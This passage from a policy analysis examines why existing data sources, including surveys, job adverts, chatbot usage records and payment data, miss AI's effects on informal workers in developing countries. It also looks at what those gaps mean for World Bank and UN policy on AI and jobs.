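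AI's indirect effects on informal workers are hard to measure because the workers affected have nothing obvious in common. Exposure scores do not capture these effects, because a food seller's score is the same whether or not the call centre across the road has cut its staff. Suppose 25 stalls sell lunch only to the call centre's 500 workers. If AI replaces 200 of those workers and the stalls find no new customers, they lose 40 per cent of their trade.

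Researchers could measure such losses by comparing places, as the Brazilian trade studies did, to see whether informal earnings fell more in districts with many call centres than in similar districts without them. They would need household surveys with enough interviews in each district, and data from before the change. To measure the effects of prices and credit, they would also need to ask traders what they pay for stock and whether lenders have refused them.

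### Asking workers whether they use AI

Labour force surveys could ask people about their use of AI, but published questions and results from developing countries are hard to find, so AI use among informal workers remains largely unmeasured. The closest equivalents are in skills surveys. PIAAC asks "Do you use a computer in your job?", and STEP asks how often work requires at least 30 minutes of thinking. Neither question would identify a market trader who writes advertisements with a chatbot on her phone.

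A labour force survey that relied on workers to mention AI themselves would miss most users, so interviewers would have to ask directly. In the Kenyan experiment, 275 of the 322 owners given the AI adviser (85 per cent) used it at least once. But when the researchers asked owners to describe recent changes to their business, without mentioning AI, only about 7 per cent of those with access brought it up.

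The wording would have to make sense to people who do not think of themselves as using AI. An interviewer could name a few popular chatbots, say that using them on a phone counts, and ask whether the person had used one for work in the past month. A second question could ask what they used it for, with answers such as writing to customers, setting prices, keeping accounts or getting advice. The shopkeeper's niece might say that she now photographs her notebook and has a chatbot add up the sales.

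A question like this would not need an especially large sample. About 30,000 of the 50,000 workers in the invented country's survey are informal. If 5 per cent of them use AI, the margin of error is about 0.35 percentage points, with the design effect of 2 assumed earlier. The survey could reliably detect an increase of about 0.7 points between two quarters with separate samples, so it would track the spread of AI far better than it would detect the loss of clerical jobs.

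Measuring what AI does to earnings would be much harder. The same survey would reach about 1,500 of the country's 300,000 food sellers, and if 5 per cent of them used AI, the sample would include only 75 users. These users would probably be younger and better educated than other sellers, and might have earned more even without it. A statistical office could reduce this problem by interviewing the same people before and after they start using AI and asking about sales and costs each time. It could also combine food sellers with other small traders to get a larger sample, but given the Kenyan results, it should still report weaker and stronger businesses separately.

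## Job adverts, business surveys and AI usage records

Few labour force surveys include questions about AI, so researchers also use quick surveys of firms and data that companies already hold, such as online job adverts, chatbot conversations and mobile payments. These sources are more recent than most official statistics and often cover dozens of countries, but each leaves out many informal workers. The former billing clerk who sells lunches from home did not find that work through an advert, and surveys of registered firms do not cover her. If she uses a chatbot, the company that runs it has a record of her questions but not of her income. If some of her customers pay by phone and others in cash, a payment company records only the phone sales.

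### Job adverts in 84 economies

An advert shows that an employer wants to hire before any hire appears in a register, so a fall in adverts can give early warning of a fall in hiring. Suppose 15 per cent of the invented country's 200,000 clerks leave their jobs each year and employers normally replace them all, with 30,000 hires. If AI leads employers to advertise and fill 20 per cent fewer of these posts, they hire 6,000 fewer people, and the number of clerks falls by 3 per cent in a year. The labour force survey in the earlier example would need more than five years to detect that loss reliably. A count of adverts could show the change within months if employers advertise these posts online.

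*Who Takes the Hit?*, by Jingyun Huang and colleagues, is a background paper for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. It covers online job adverts in 84 economies, half of them high-income, from 2021 to 2025. The adverts come from Lightcast, a company that gathers them from job boards and employers' websites. Three of the paper's four authors, Liu, Wang and Yu, also studied the United States in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*. They compared occupations that AI could easily replace with others that were similarly exposed but harder to replace. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, adverts for the first group fell by an average of 12 per cent relative to the second.

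Among the 84 economies, adverts for easily replaced roles fell clearly in the high-income countries. The estimated effect in the rest was much smaller and not statistically significant. The World Bank attributes this to slower adoption of AI, which fits its estimate that only 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation. But it calls its conclusions tentative because the "available data are not fully representative of low- and middle-income countries". It also does not rule out displacement in other parts of these economies.

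Demand for workers can fall in particular places even when the average effect is not statistically significant. The World Bank also cites a study of Chinese job adverts from 2018 to 2024, which found that generative AI had reduced demand for workers, especially in entry-level jobs, in well-paid jobs and in the larger, richer cities.

Even a precise estimate of zero would apply only to jobs that employers advertise online. It would not cover a shopkeeper who uses a chatbot to keep his accounts instead of paying his niece to do it. Suppose employers in one country fill 100,000 bookkeeping and office jobs a year, 5,000 of them through online adverts and the rest through relatives, neighbours and former colleagues. If AI cuts hiring through these personal contacts by a tenth and leaves online hiring unchanged, 9,500 people miss out on work and the number of adverts stays the same.

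### Who is missing from South Asia's adverts

The size of this gap is clearest in South Asia. In its October 2025 *South Asia Development Update*, the World Bank (2025) compared the mix of occupations in 28 million Lightcast adverts from August 2020 to February 2025 with the mix in household surveys.

| Occupation group | Share of online adverts (%) | Share of jobs in labour force surveys (%) |
|---|---|---|
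| Managers | 22.0 | 2.6 |
| Professionals | 51.5 | 5.7 |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 15.6 | 3.9 |
| Clerical workers | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Service and sales workers | 3.4 | 14.5 |
| Craft workers and machine operators | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Farm, forestry and fishery workers | 0.05 | 36.3 |
| Elementary occupations, such as labourers | 0.5 | 15.0 |

The first four groups account for 94 per cent of adverts but only 14 per cent of jobs. Adverts count openings and surveys count people in work, so the two columns would differ a little even if every employer advertised online. But that doesn't explain why casual labourers hardly appear in the adverts, since they change jobs often and should have more openings per job. Almost all the adverts are for city jobs, and most are in India. The World Bank says its results apply mainly to "a small slice of South Asia's labor force". It adds that the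 data leave out online freelancing, another important source of work for moderately skilled young South Asians.

To estimate ChatGPT's effect, the World Bank used this equation for each occupation and month:

log(adverts) = α + β × (1 if after November 2022, otherwise 0) × (exposure to AI) + occupation effect + month effect

The occupation effect accounts for lasting differences in the number of adverts between occupations, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed all occupations equally. The estimate of β is −0.28, which means that after ChatGPT's release an occupation had about 24 per cent fewer adverts (1 − e^−0.28) than if its adverts had changed by the same proportion as those of an occupation one unit lower on the exposure index.

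Most of the decline was in jobs where AI can most easily replace people, such as software development, accounting and proofreading. Adverts for call centre agents fell 24 per cent relative to those for machine operators, while adverts for lawyers, teachers and architects, who are exposed but harder to replace, did not clearly fall. Among jobs that required only secondary school, adverts fell 24 per cent more in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure than in those at the 25th, but there was no significant difference among jobs requiring a degree. The decline therefore hurts people with the billing clerk's schooling, at least those who look for work online.

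In a press release, the World Bank (2025) summarised the result as a fall of around 20 per cent in adverts for the most exposed and replaceable jobs "relative to other occupations". The *World Development Report* repeats the figure without that qualification, which matters because the number of adverts for these jobs rose. In one comparison, it grew by an average of 41 per cent, compared with 96 per cent in the least exposed occupations. According to the World Bank's summary of the findings, *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, jobs that are both highly exposed and easily replaced make up only 7 per cent of all jobs in the region.

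The *World Development Report* has a second, much smaller estimate for South Asia, based on 196,202 firms. Adverts fell by 1.6 per cent for a rise in exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile. This estimate may be smaller partly because it averages over all kinds of exposed work, while the 20 per cent figure covers only the jobs that AI can most easily replace. The decline was larger at multinational companies than at local ones. The World Bank suggests that multinationals can move automated work between countries more easily and that local firms have been slower to adopt AI. But even the local firms in this sample advertise online, which family workshops seldom do.

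### When the adverts themselves change

The World Bank warns that the bias in its South Asian data may change over time as Lightcast's coverage changes. This could make exposed jobs appear to decline when they have not. Suppose adverts for accountants rise from 1,000 to 1,200 a month because firms are growing. Factories grow just as fast, but some of them also start advertising for machine operators on websites instead of at the factory gate, so those adverts rise from 100 to 150. Adverts for accountants have then fallen by 20 per cent relative to those for machine operators (1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8), although AI has affected neither job.

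The World Bank found that adverts for jobs exposed to AI fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which a gradual move online would not easily explain. But the speed of the drop also casts a little doubt on AI as the cause, because most employers would have needed time to work out which posts they could do without. Technology companies worldwide were also cutting back on hiring in late 2022, after a pandemic hiring boom.

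Researchers disagree about how to interpret adverts even in the United States, where online coverage is much better. In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026) also used Lightcast data but, unlike Liu and colleagues, found little sign of a distinct decline due to AI. In *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) found that adverts for junior staff in exposed occupations fell more than those for senior staff, but the gap opened in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They link the gap to how suitable the jobs were for remote work. The South Asian data show a similar weakness in exposed entry-level jobs, so the same explanation could apply there. The contrast between rich and poor countries in the 84-economy study may therefore partly reflect differences in their pandemic hiring booms.

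Adverts are more useful when combined with data on people. Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, used 1.6 million Chinese adverts to measure employers' demand for AI skills in each city and year, and linked it to individuals' wages. A similar study could compare informal workers' earnings in cities where adverts for office jobs fell by different amounts. It would need a household survey that had interviewed enough informal workers in each city, whether or not they had ever answered an advert.

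### The World Bank's survey of firms

For the *World Development Report*, the World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 formal firms in seven countries in 2026 about their use of AI. All had at least five employees, and 1,355 were in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 392 in the United States, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan. The averages for the six developing countries give each country equal weight, so Jordan counts as much as India.

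| Share of firms using AI (%) | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, all firms | 20 | 34 |
| Chatbots, 5–19 workers | 17 | 24 |
| Chatbots, 20 or more workers | 27 | 51 |
| AI agents or automated processes, all firms | 10 | 24 |
| AI agents or automated processes, 5–19 workers | 8 | 14 |
| AI agents or automated processes, 20 or more workers | 14 | 42 |

The second kind of use is probably more relevant to displacement, because a firm that automates its invoicing may need fewer clerks, while a firm whose owner asks a chatbot for advice may not. Use also varied widely between countries, with overall adoption close to the American level in Kenya and Nigeria and lower in the other four. But the Kenyan sample had only 360 firms, so a result of 20 per cent would have a margin of error of at least 4 percentage points.

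The survey covers a small part of the workforce in the poorer countries. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed and almost 90 per cent are in businesses with fewer than ten people, according to the same report. The survey leaves out every unregistered business and every registered one with fewer than five employees. It includes registered firms with five to nine employees, so the 90 per cent figure is not the share of workers it misses. It also counts firms instead of workers, so a shop with six staff affects the unadjusted share of users as much as a factory with 600.

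The Indian survey also misses some office work. Its documentation, published by the World Bank (2026), lists manufacturing, construction, trade, transport, hotels and restaurants, information and communication, professional services and two smaller service categories, but not banks, schools or hospitals. The list omits the separate industry code for call centres, so a company that only answers calls for other businesses would fall outside the survey, although its workers are among the most exposed to AI.

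Interviewers telephoned the Indian firms in March and April 2026, choosing from 10,479 that had already taken part in a longer survey. Researchers can therefore link a firm's answers about AI to its earlier answers about staff and sales. However, firms that closed between the two surveys could not answer the second. If competitors with AI drove small firms out of business, the survey would record the competitors' use of AI but not the jobs lost at the firms that closed.

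The World Bank also asked firms how they expected AI to change the size of their workforce over the next three years. Few expected to cut jobs, and on average they forecast growth of 6 or 7 per cent in both the United States and the developing countries. These forecasts can be correct even if total employment does not rise. If a restaurant uses AI to plan its menus and deliveries and hires two more cooks, it may take customers from ten food stalls, none of which are in the survey.

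### How the choice of firms changes the result

Estimates of AI use vary widely even between surveys of American firms. The US Census Bureau found that 19.8 per cent of firms were using AI in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The World Bank's figure for chatbots alone was 34 per cent. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, which summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives, puts use at 69 per cent across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The surveys differ in their questions, respondents and firm sizes.

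The two American figures, 19.8 and 34 per cent, differ by about as much as the World Bank's figures for the United States and the six developing countries. The World Bank used comparable methods in all seven countries, so its comparison is still reasonable for firms of this kind. But comparing one country's official figure with another country's figure from a different survey would be a mistake.

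Surveying a narrower group of firms can also make AI appear more common in poorer countries. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports on a June 2025 survey of more than 2,200 firms with private investors in over 85 countries. About 40 per cent of the firms used AI. These firms had already convinced investors that they could grow, so they are even less typical than registered firms in general.

Businesses do not seem to need modern systems to use AI. In Nigeria, 21 per cent of surveyed firms that kept their records mainly by hand used some form of AI, mostly chatbots on phones. Unregistered businesses may well use it in the same way. The World Bank could find out by adding a few questions to its surveys of informal businesses, such as the one of city squares in Ghana.

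### From a conversation to an occupation

Chatbot companies have records of actual use, which exposure scores and adverts don't provide. Anthropic, the American maker of the chatbot Claude, publishes anonymised usage data by country. To turn conversations into figures about occupations, researchers match each conversation in a sample to a task in the American O*NET database. They then assign the conversation to an occupation that normally involves that task and count how often each occupation appears in each country.

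This method identifies the task but not the person doing it. If the lunch seller asks a chatbot to work out the cost of a meal, write an advert and reply to an unhappy customer, the records could list her questions under cost estimator, marketing specialist and customer service representative. These are all office jobs, and none of her questions would count as work by an informal food seller. Similarly, a registered accountant, a freelancer paid in cash and a student could ask the same question about a spreadsheet and all appear under the same occupation.

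The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* used Anthropic's data for one week in November 2025 and a country index that works roughly as follows:

Usage index = (country's share of Claude use) ÷ (country's share of the working-age population)

A country's score is its share of use divided by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 1 per cent of the use and 2 per cent of the working-age population would score 0.5. High-income countries averaged 2.02, about four times the average for middle-income countries. In middle-income countries, tasks associated with information and communications technology made up 48 per cent of use and those associated with teaching another 24 per cent. In high-income countries, these two types of task together made up just over half of use.

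The World Bank interprets these as the shares of IT workers and teachers among users, and notes that more than half of teachers in many middle-income countries say they use AI. Teachers probably do account for part of the 24 per cent, but a pupil asking for help with fractions may produce much the same conversation as a teacher preparing a lesson on them, so some of it could come from people who have no job.

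The same problem affects the World Bank's main conclusion, that exposure indices are "remarkably accurate predictors" of AI use. The index it highlights and the usage data both rely on O*NET. If AI is good at writing code, the index will rate programmers as highly exposed, and any request to Claude for code will count as use by programmers, whoever makes it. The match between the index and the usage data is therefore good evidence that people use AI for tasks it can do well, but much weaker evidence that they work in the occupations rated as exposed.

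### Concentrated use, or concentrated records

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an IMF working paper, uses five rounds of Anthropic's data from January 2025 to February 2026 to build an index of how far the value of AI use is concentrated in a few occupations. The index is close to its maximum of 1 in developing economies, where nearly all the value comes from a small group of professionals, and averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries. Concentration has fallen in many high-income countries. Use has spread to other occupations more slowly where English is not an official language.

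The general pattern is believable because it fits surveys and internet figures that show less access to AI in poorer countries. But classifying the lunch seller's questions as marketing and accounting would make AI use look more professional than it is. The data also cover only one company's chatbot. If programmers prefer Claude while traders use a free assistant inside a messaging app, Claude's records will overstate how concentrated AI use is in the country as a whole.

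Fan and Nguyen also estimate that AI currently saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. They call this an indicative measure of the labour cost of that time. It does not show that employers have cut wages by that amount or dismissed anyone. An employee may use the time she saves to do more work, or her employer may hire one fewer person. Because the estimate values time at its labour cost, an hour saved by someone who earns $1 an hour counts one thirtieth as much as an hour saved by someone who earns $30, although an extra dollar may matter far more to the first person.

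AI usage records are sparsest where informal work is most common. The World Bank left low-income countries out of its analysis of Claude use because it had too few observations. For ChatGPT, the *World Development Report* uses estimates of website traffic from the analytics company Semrush instead of OpenAI's records. In April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries.

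The estimates count internet addresses, so one person with a laptop and a phone can appear as two users. The World Bank expects this to inflate the figures most in rich countries. Website traffic data also exclude people who use a chatbot through an app, or through WhatsApp as the Kenyan business owners did. This undercount may be larger where people mainly go online by phone. Both errors would exaggerate the gap between rich and poor countries, though they are unlikely to explain a difference of about 36 to 1.

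A country can also have many AI users even if its rate of use is low. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025 came from middle-income countries and less than 1 per cent from low-income ones. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam were among the largest users, and all four have many informal workers. Chatbot companies could estimate how many of their users work informally by asking a random sample in each country a few questions from the national labour force survey, including whether their work is registered and what they earn. This would still leave out people who don't use AI, including those who lose customers or jobs because others use it.

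### Phone records and digital payments

Mobile phone and payment companies have data on many people who appear in no employment register. In Kenya, the mobile money service M-PESA used AI to assess the creditworthiness of 18 million people who previously had no bank account, according to the *World Development Report*. The system analysed their payments and use of prepaid phone credit. Lenders in India and Brazil use similar methods. These models predict loan repayment rather than detect job loss, but the same payment data could show a fall in a trader's sales within days.

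Phone payment records could show a rise when sales are falling. Suppose a lunch seller takes in 1,800 pesos a month and customers pay 40 per cent of it by phone, so the payment company records 720 pesos. A year later, her total sales have fallen by a fifth, to 1,440 pesos, but customers now pay 60 per cent of that by phone. The company records 864 pesos, an increase of a fifth. Money from relatives can also look like sales if it goes to the same account as customers' payments. The World Bank warns that credit scoring will not help excluded groups unless the underlying data cover the transactions of women, informal workers and small farmers.

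Mobile phone records of calls and locations cover people who pay only in cash, and many more people in developing countries have a mobile phone than a smartphone. But it is hard to infer someone's work from these records. If a clerk's phone is no longer near her office on weekdays, she may have lost her job, started working from home or given the phone to her sister. Phone ownership is still limited in low-income countries, so the poorest workers are the most likely to be missing from the records.

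Governments have already tried using phone data to decide who should receive help. After reviewing a test in Bangladesh, the World Bank called algorithms based on such data "not yet a solution for identifying poor people for assistance". Detecting displaced workers would probably be harder still, because an algorithm would have to notice a change in one person's phone use and distinguish job loss from a holiday, an illness or a new phone, rather than pick up lasting differences between people, such as how much they spend on calls.

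Researchers could test how well these records reflect work and income by asking people in a labour force survey for permission to link their phone or payment data to their answers. They would then know which changes in the records followed the loss of a job. They would have to repeat the test regularly, because a pattern that results from a fall in income this year may result from a cheaper phone tariff next year.

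## What the gaps mean for international decisions on AI

In its *World Development Report* of August 2026, the World Bank concluded that the risk of AI disrupting jobs is "less imminent" in developing countries than in rich ones. This conclusion affects which policies the Bank recommends first, but part of the evidence for it comes from data that leave out most informal workers. The same gaps could affect who gets help if AI takes people's work, because the Bank suggests using unemployment claims and employment figures to decide when extra support begins.

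### From a finding to a headline

Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the report, put the point more strongly in a United Nations clip for broadcasters, *World Bank / World Development Report* (2026). He called the threat "much less imminent" because many more people in developing countries do manual work. The World Bank's press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), gave the main figures: generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. But it left out the report's warning that the data on job losses do not fully represent poorer countries.

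The Indian broadcaster NDTV then ran the story under the headline *Why India Has Less To Fear From AI*. But the 4.5 per cent is an average for all low- and middle-income countries, and India has unusually large call-centre and software industries. Most of the data showing the relative fall in South Asian adverts for exposed office jobs, described earlier, also came from India.

The message also shapes the World Bank's advice to developing countries, which is to concentrate on productivity, public services and local problems rather than copy rich countries' worries about mass job losses. Under its three-stage policy plan, countries first adopt existing AI, then adapt it to local needs, and finally advance the technology themselves. Subsidised retraining for vulnerable workers comes in the second stage. If AI is already costing unregistered people their income, this order could leave them waiting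 for retraining.

### What the message rests on

| Premise | Main evidence | Are informal workers included? |
|---|---|---|
| Most people do manual work | Occupations recorded in household surveys | Yes |
| AI could automate fewer jobs | Exposure scores applied to those occupations | Yes, but the scores assume standard tasks |
| Firms and people use less AI | A survey of firms, and website traffic | Unregistered firms are missing, and traffic data do not show who has a job |
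| AI has reduced hiring less | Online job adverts | Mostly not |
| Employment has grown in exposed sectors | ILO employment data, 2012 to 2023 | Yes, but the data mostly predate ChatGPT |

The evidence on manual work is the most solid. An exposure score may misjudge a shopkeeper's niece who keeps the accounts, but it is implausible that hundreds of millions of farmers, builders and street traders actually do office work. So generative AI can probably automate a smaller share of jobs in poor countries than in rich ones.

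Developing countries may have a smaller share of jobs at risk from AI than rich countries, but more jobs at risk in total. They have 80 per cent of the world's workers, according to an earlier World Bank blog post, *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. With about 3.6 billion people in work worldwide, the Bank's rates would put roughly 130 million jobs at risk in developing countries and 100 million in rich ones. These totals are rough because an average across countries may differ from the rate for all their workers combined. A fund that allocated money by the percentage of jobs at risk would favour rich countries, while one that used the number of people affected might not.

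Exposure scores also cannot show when disruption will come. To judge timing, the Bank relies on adoption rates, which are lower in poorer countries. This is reasonable for a billing clerk whose employer has yet to buy the software, but less so for a freelance translator in Nairobi whose clients are in London. She can lose work when they start using AI, even if few Kenyans use it. Call centres with foreign customers face the same risk, and the Bank acknowledges that AI is already putting pressure on them.

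The advert study found a clear fall only in rich countries, but few informal jobs are advertised online. Employment growth in exposed sectors adds little evidence, because the data cover at most one full year after ChatGPT's release, and finance and IT were growing in many developing countries long before the release.

The Bank calls its conclusions on job losses tentative and warns that even small losses could matter a great deal. In Kenya, IT, finance and professional services provided only 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019. In some countries in the Middle East and North Africa, youth unemployment exceeds 25 or 30 per cent and is concentrated among educated people. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have tried to export the services that AI can now perform.

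The Bank's projections depend heavily on whether AI can do manual work. In its moderate scenario, AI could affect 25 per cent of employment in low- and middle-income countries by 2035. If AI could also do routine manual work, the share would exceed 50 per cent. The second figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it is based on the assumption that a tenth of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed each year.

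The joint ILO and World Bank study of 135 countries, written as background for the same report, has a less reassuring emphasis. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* sums it up in the study's own phrase, "small buffer, big bottlenecks". This is compatible with the Bank's message, because poor countries may have less disruption than rich ones and still have it before they see the benefits. A minister who read only the headlines would learn that the disruption may be smaller, but not that it may arrive before the benefits.

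### What the UN and the ILO have produced

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI for governments. The panel has no power to regulate or distribute money. Its findings feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to manage the technology (UN News, 2026). The panel published preliminary findings on 1 July 2026, and the Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. A comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and the panel plans shorter briefs on particular topics in the meantime.

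The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes a survey of economists, whose median forecast for annual productivity growth by 2030 was 1.2 per cent, or 1.9 to 2.0 per cent if AI advances rapidly. Most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same pace of AI progress, and it was mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI. In countries where most work is informal, this is what official statistics are worst at showing. The panel says that when AI creates, transforms or degrades work is still an open question.

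It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The problem is worse in most low-income countries, which publish no regular labour data. Waiting a year or two there would not produce the missing evidence unless someone also paid for a survey.

The ILO has contributed the international definition of informal employment, estimates of how common it is, and the index of which jobs AI could affect. None of them measures displacement. Dawn's *Trade and AI cloud job outlook* reports that the ILO's annual outlook lists rising AI adoption among several developments that make it harder to improve working conditions by expanding jobs in trade. The others include weak foreign investment and uncertainty over trade policy, so even if informal work in export industries got worse, AI would be only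 one of several possible causes.

When international bodies publish a figure on AI and jobs, they could also state what share of the country's workers it covers, without collecting any new data. Readers would then know, for example, that a fall in jobs on Brazil's employment register concerns only about half the workforce.

### What the UN's indicator of informality can show

Governments already have an agreed measure of informal work. Indicator 8.3.1 of the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030, is:

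Indicator 8.3.1 = (people in informal employment ÷ all people in employment) × 100

The share of workers who are informal can rise, fall or stay the same when AI harms workers, so it is a poor way to monitor AI's effects. The table shows this for the invented country of 10 million workers, 6 million of them informal.

| Event | Informal workers | All workers | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.0 million | 10.0 million | 60.0% |
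| 100,000 registered clerks lose their jobs and take up informal work | 6.1 million | 10.0 million | 61.0% |
| 100,000 registered clerks lose their jobs and stop working | 6.0 million | 9.9 million | 60.6% |
| 100,000 informal freelancers lose their clients and stop working | 5.9 million | 9.9 million | 59.6% |
| 300,000 food sellers each lose a sixth of their income | 6.0 million | 10.0 million | 60.0% |

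The informal share of employment rises when clerks in formal jobs stop working, even if nobody has moved into informal work. If informal freelancers lose all their work, the share falls, as it did in Mexico in April 2020, and a government could report the fall as progress.

Most of these changes are also too small to detect. The survey of 50,000 workers described earlier could reliably detect a change of about 1.2 percentage points in the indicator between two quarters with separate samples, or about 0.8 points between the averages of two full years. Only the largest change in the table is big enough to detect even with full-year averages. The indicator's standard breakdowns are by sector and sex, so a statistical office would need its own survey records to separate clerks from other workers.

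The indicator is much better at showing who would miss out on a policy. In the least developed countries, a scheme that helps only people in formal jobs excludes almost nine workers in ten, regardless of AI's effects.

### Support that begins with a registered layoff

In a chapter on social safety nets, the World Bank proposes "adaptive" systems that expand support automatically when certain figures cross a threshold. It suggests three possible triggers for AI-related disruption: a sharp rise in unemployment claims in an occupation, an unusually large fall in a sector's employment, or signs that firms in exposed industries are automating their work. Help could then arrive within weeks instead of after a long political debate. But each trigger depends on data in which unregistered workers are hard to identify.

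Suppose 1,000 people lose their bookkeeping work to AI, and only 400 of them had registered jobs. Worldwide, about 70 per cent of formal-sector workers contribute to at least one social protection scheme, according to the Bank. If that share of the 400 had unemployment insurance, 280 people could claim and the other 720 could not. The figure of 280 is probably too high, because the 70 per cent includes people who contribute only to a pension or health scheme. For the same reason, the 37 per cent of informal workers who contribute to some scheme cannot all expect a payment when they lose work.

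Three in four people in low-income countries receive no benefits if they lose their job. Across low- and middle-income countries, 1.6 billion workers have no social protection, and another 400 million would receive too little to keep them out of poverty or cushion the loss of a job.

Claims would also miss young people nobody hired and food sellers who lost customers to former clerks, since neither group has lost a registered job.

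A scheme triggered by falls in registered employment could miss real job losses or respond to falls that don't reflect lost work. When app drivers joined Mexico's register in July 2025, the increase could have offset a large loss elsewhere and kept a scheme based on the total from responding. When most of those registrations disappeared, a scheme for transport workers might have begun paying out, although the fall did not mean that a million drivers had stopped driving.

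Signs of automation could give earlier warning because they can appear before anyone is dismissed. However, a survey of AI use that covers only registered firms would miss an unregistered family shop that now uses AI for the accounts a niece used to do. A firm that automates invoicing may also keep its clerks and give them other work, so payments based on AI adoption alone would go to some people who had lost nothing.

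An international fund that used the same figures would repeat these errors between countries. Suppose two countries each lose 100,000 jobs to AI, and a fund pays $500 for every registered job lost. If 90 per cent of the lost jobs were registered in one country and 15 per cent in the other, the first would receive $45 million and the second $7.5 million. Such a fund could also favour places that lost fewer jobs overall. After Brazil's tariff cuts, it would have favoured the regions with weak enforcement of labour law, where total employment held up best.

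Retraining has similar problems. Employers are the main source of adult learning in most countries, according to the Bank, and self-employed people have no employer to pay for a course. Governments spend up to 0.35 per cent of GDP on labour market programmes in high-income countries, less than 0.10 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, and even less in poorer ones. The Bank recommends that low-income countries start forecasting which skills they need by surveying employers and analysing job adverts. If they used only those sources, they would plan courses around the jobs that registered firms advertise, and might offer few courses to market traders or home-based cooks. Kenya's Ajira Digital programme, by contrast, adapts its courses to informal and gig workers.

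### Benefits that do not depend on a job

The Bank includes informal workers in its proposals. It wants benefits to follow people from job to job, and describes several schemes that already reach workers without a formal employer. Rwanda's EjoHeza lets people save for the long term using a mobile phone and a national digital identity, with no minimum contribution. Thailand subsidises premiums for informal workers who join a pension scheme, and Costa Rica pays part of the contributions of self-employed people.

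These schemes would help a displaced clerk keep her pension when she starts selling lunches, but a savings account is little use to someone who has never earned enough to save. EjoHeza also took five years to reach 3 million savers. A government that started a similar scheme after AI had begun to displace people would probably be too late to help the first of them. Togo's emergency cash programme, Novissi, was able to pay informal workers soon after the pandemic began because mobile money was already widespread there.

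How soon informal workers would benefit from the Bank's plan depends on whom it reaches first. The Bank suggests extending coverage first to formal employees, larger firms and major platforms, where administration is easiest, and then to the most exposed workers. It also suggests giving subsidies first to those at highest risk of losing their jobs to AI. If governments judge that risk from exposure scores, a registered bookkeeper would be among the first to get a subsidy and a food seller outside a call centre among the last, even if she was about to lose 40 per cent of her customers.

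The size of the group needing help is also uncertain. The Bank estimates that workers and firms that are highly exposed to AI but poorly placed to use it account for about 10 per cent of employment in low- and middle-income countries, or about 43 million workers. But a tenth of the workforce across all these countries would be nearer 290 million people, so the 43 million may come from a smaller set of countries. Anyone estimating the cost of a support scheme would need to know which figure to use, because the cost could differ almost sevenfold.

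### Divided labour markets

The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has published a more basic criticism of benefits tied to formal jobs. It describes a "two-tier trap", in which a minority of workers have labour rights and social insurance while up to 80 per cent have neither. Because employers help to pay for the benefits, registered workers cost more, so firms hire off the books or do not hire at all. This leaves most workers unprotected and makes it harder for anyone to move from a shrinking occupation to a growing one.

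AI could deepen this division. The centre cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,179 customer service agents at an American software firm, 83 per cent of them based outside the United States. An AI assistant raised the rate at which agents solved customers' problems by 14 per cent on average, and by 34 per cent among novices and less skilled agents. The centre argues that in a divided labour market, gains like these go to the protected minority while everyone else bears the losses. This is plausible, but the study covered only one company's employees and could not show the effects on people outside it. In the Kenyan experiment, stronger small businesses may also have gained from an AI adviser, so the benefits could extend beyond the formal sector.

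AI could also reduce the payroll contributions that fund some benefits. If the invented country lost 100,000 of its 4 million registered jobs, and the clerks who lost them had earned average pay, contributions would fall by about 2.5 per cent just as more people needed support. The UN's scientific panel also asks what would happen to taxes on labour income if AI shifted earnings from workers to owners of capital.

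The centre recommends paying for health cover, pensions and unemployment support from general taxation, so that they no longer depend on the kind of job someone has. It also recommends better basic education and policies to raise productivity in local services such as shops, care and hospitality. It cites Brazil's Bolsa Família, a tax-funded cash transfer, and Rwanda's community health insurance as examples of progress.

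If the cost of formal employment keeps people off the books, as the centre argues, lowering it should bring many of them onto the payroll. But the centre also cites Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer's finding that informal firms rarely become formal even when registration gets cheaper. Both could be true if the main effect is on registered firms that hide some of their staff. A supermarket might then put its shelf stacker on the payroll, while a woman selling vegetables on the pavement outside would stay unregistered. She would still gain from health cover that did not depend on registration.

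Politics may be a bigger obstacle than economics. The centre expects resistance from public-sector unions, from formal workers who have already paid for their benefits and from the agencies that run the present system. Informal workers have more to gain, but they are spread out and poorly organised.

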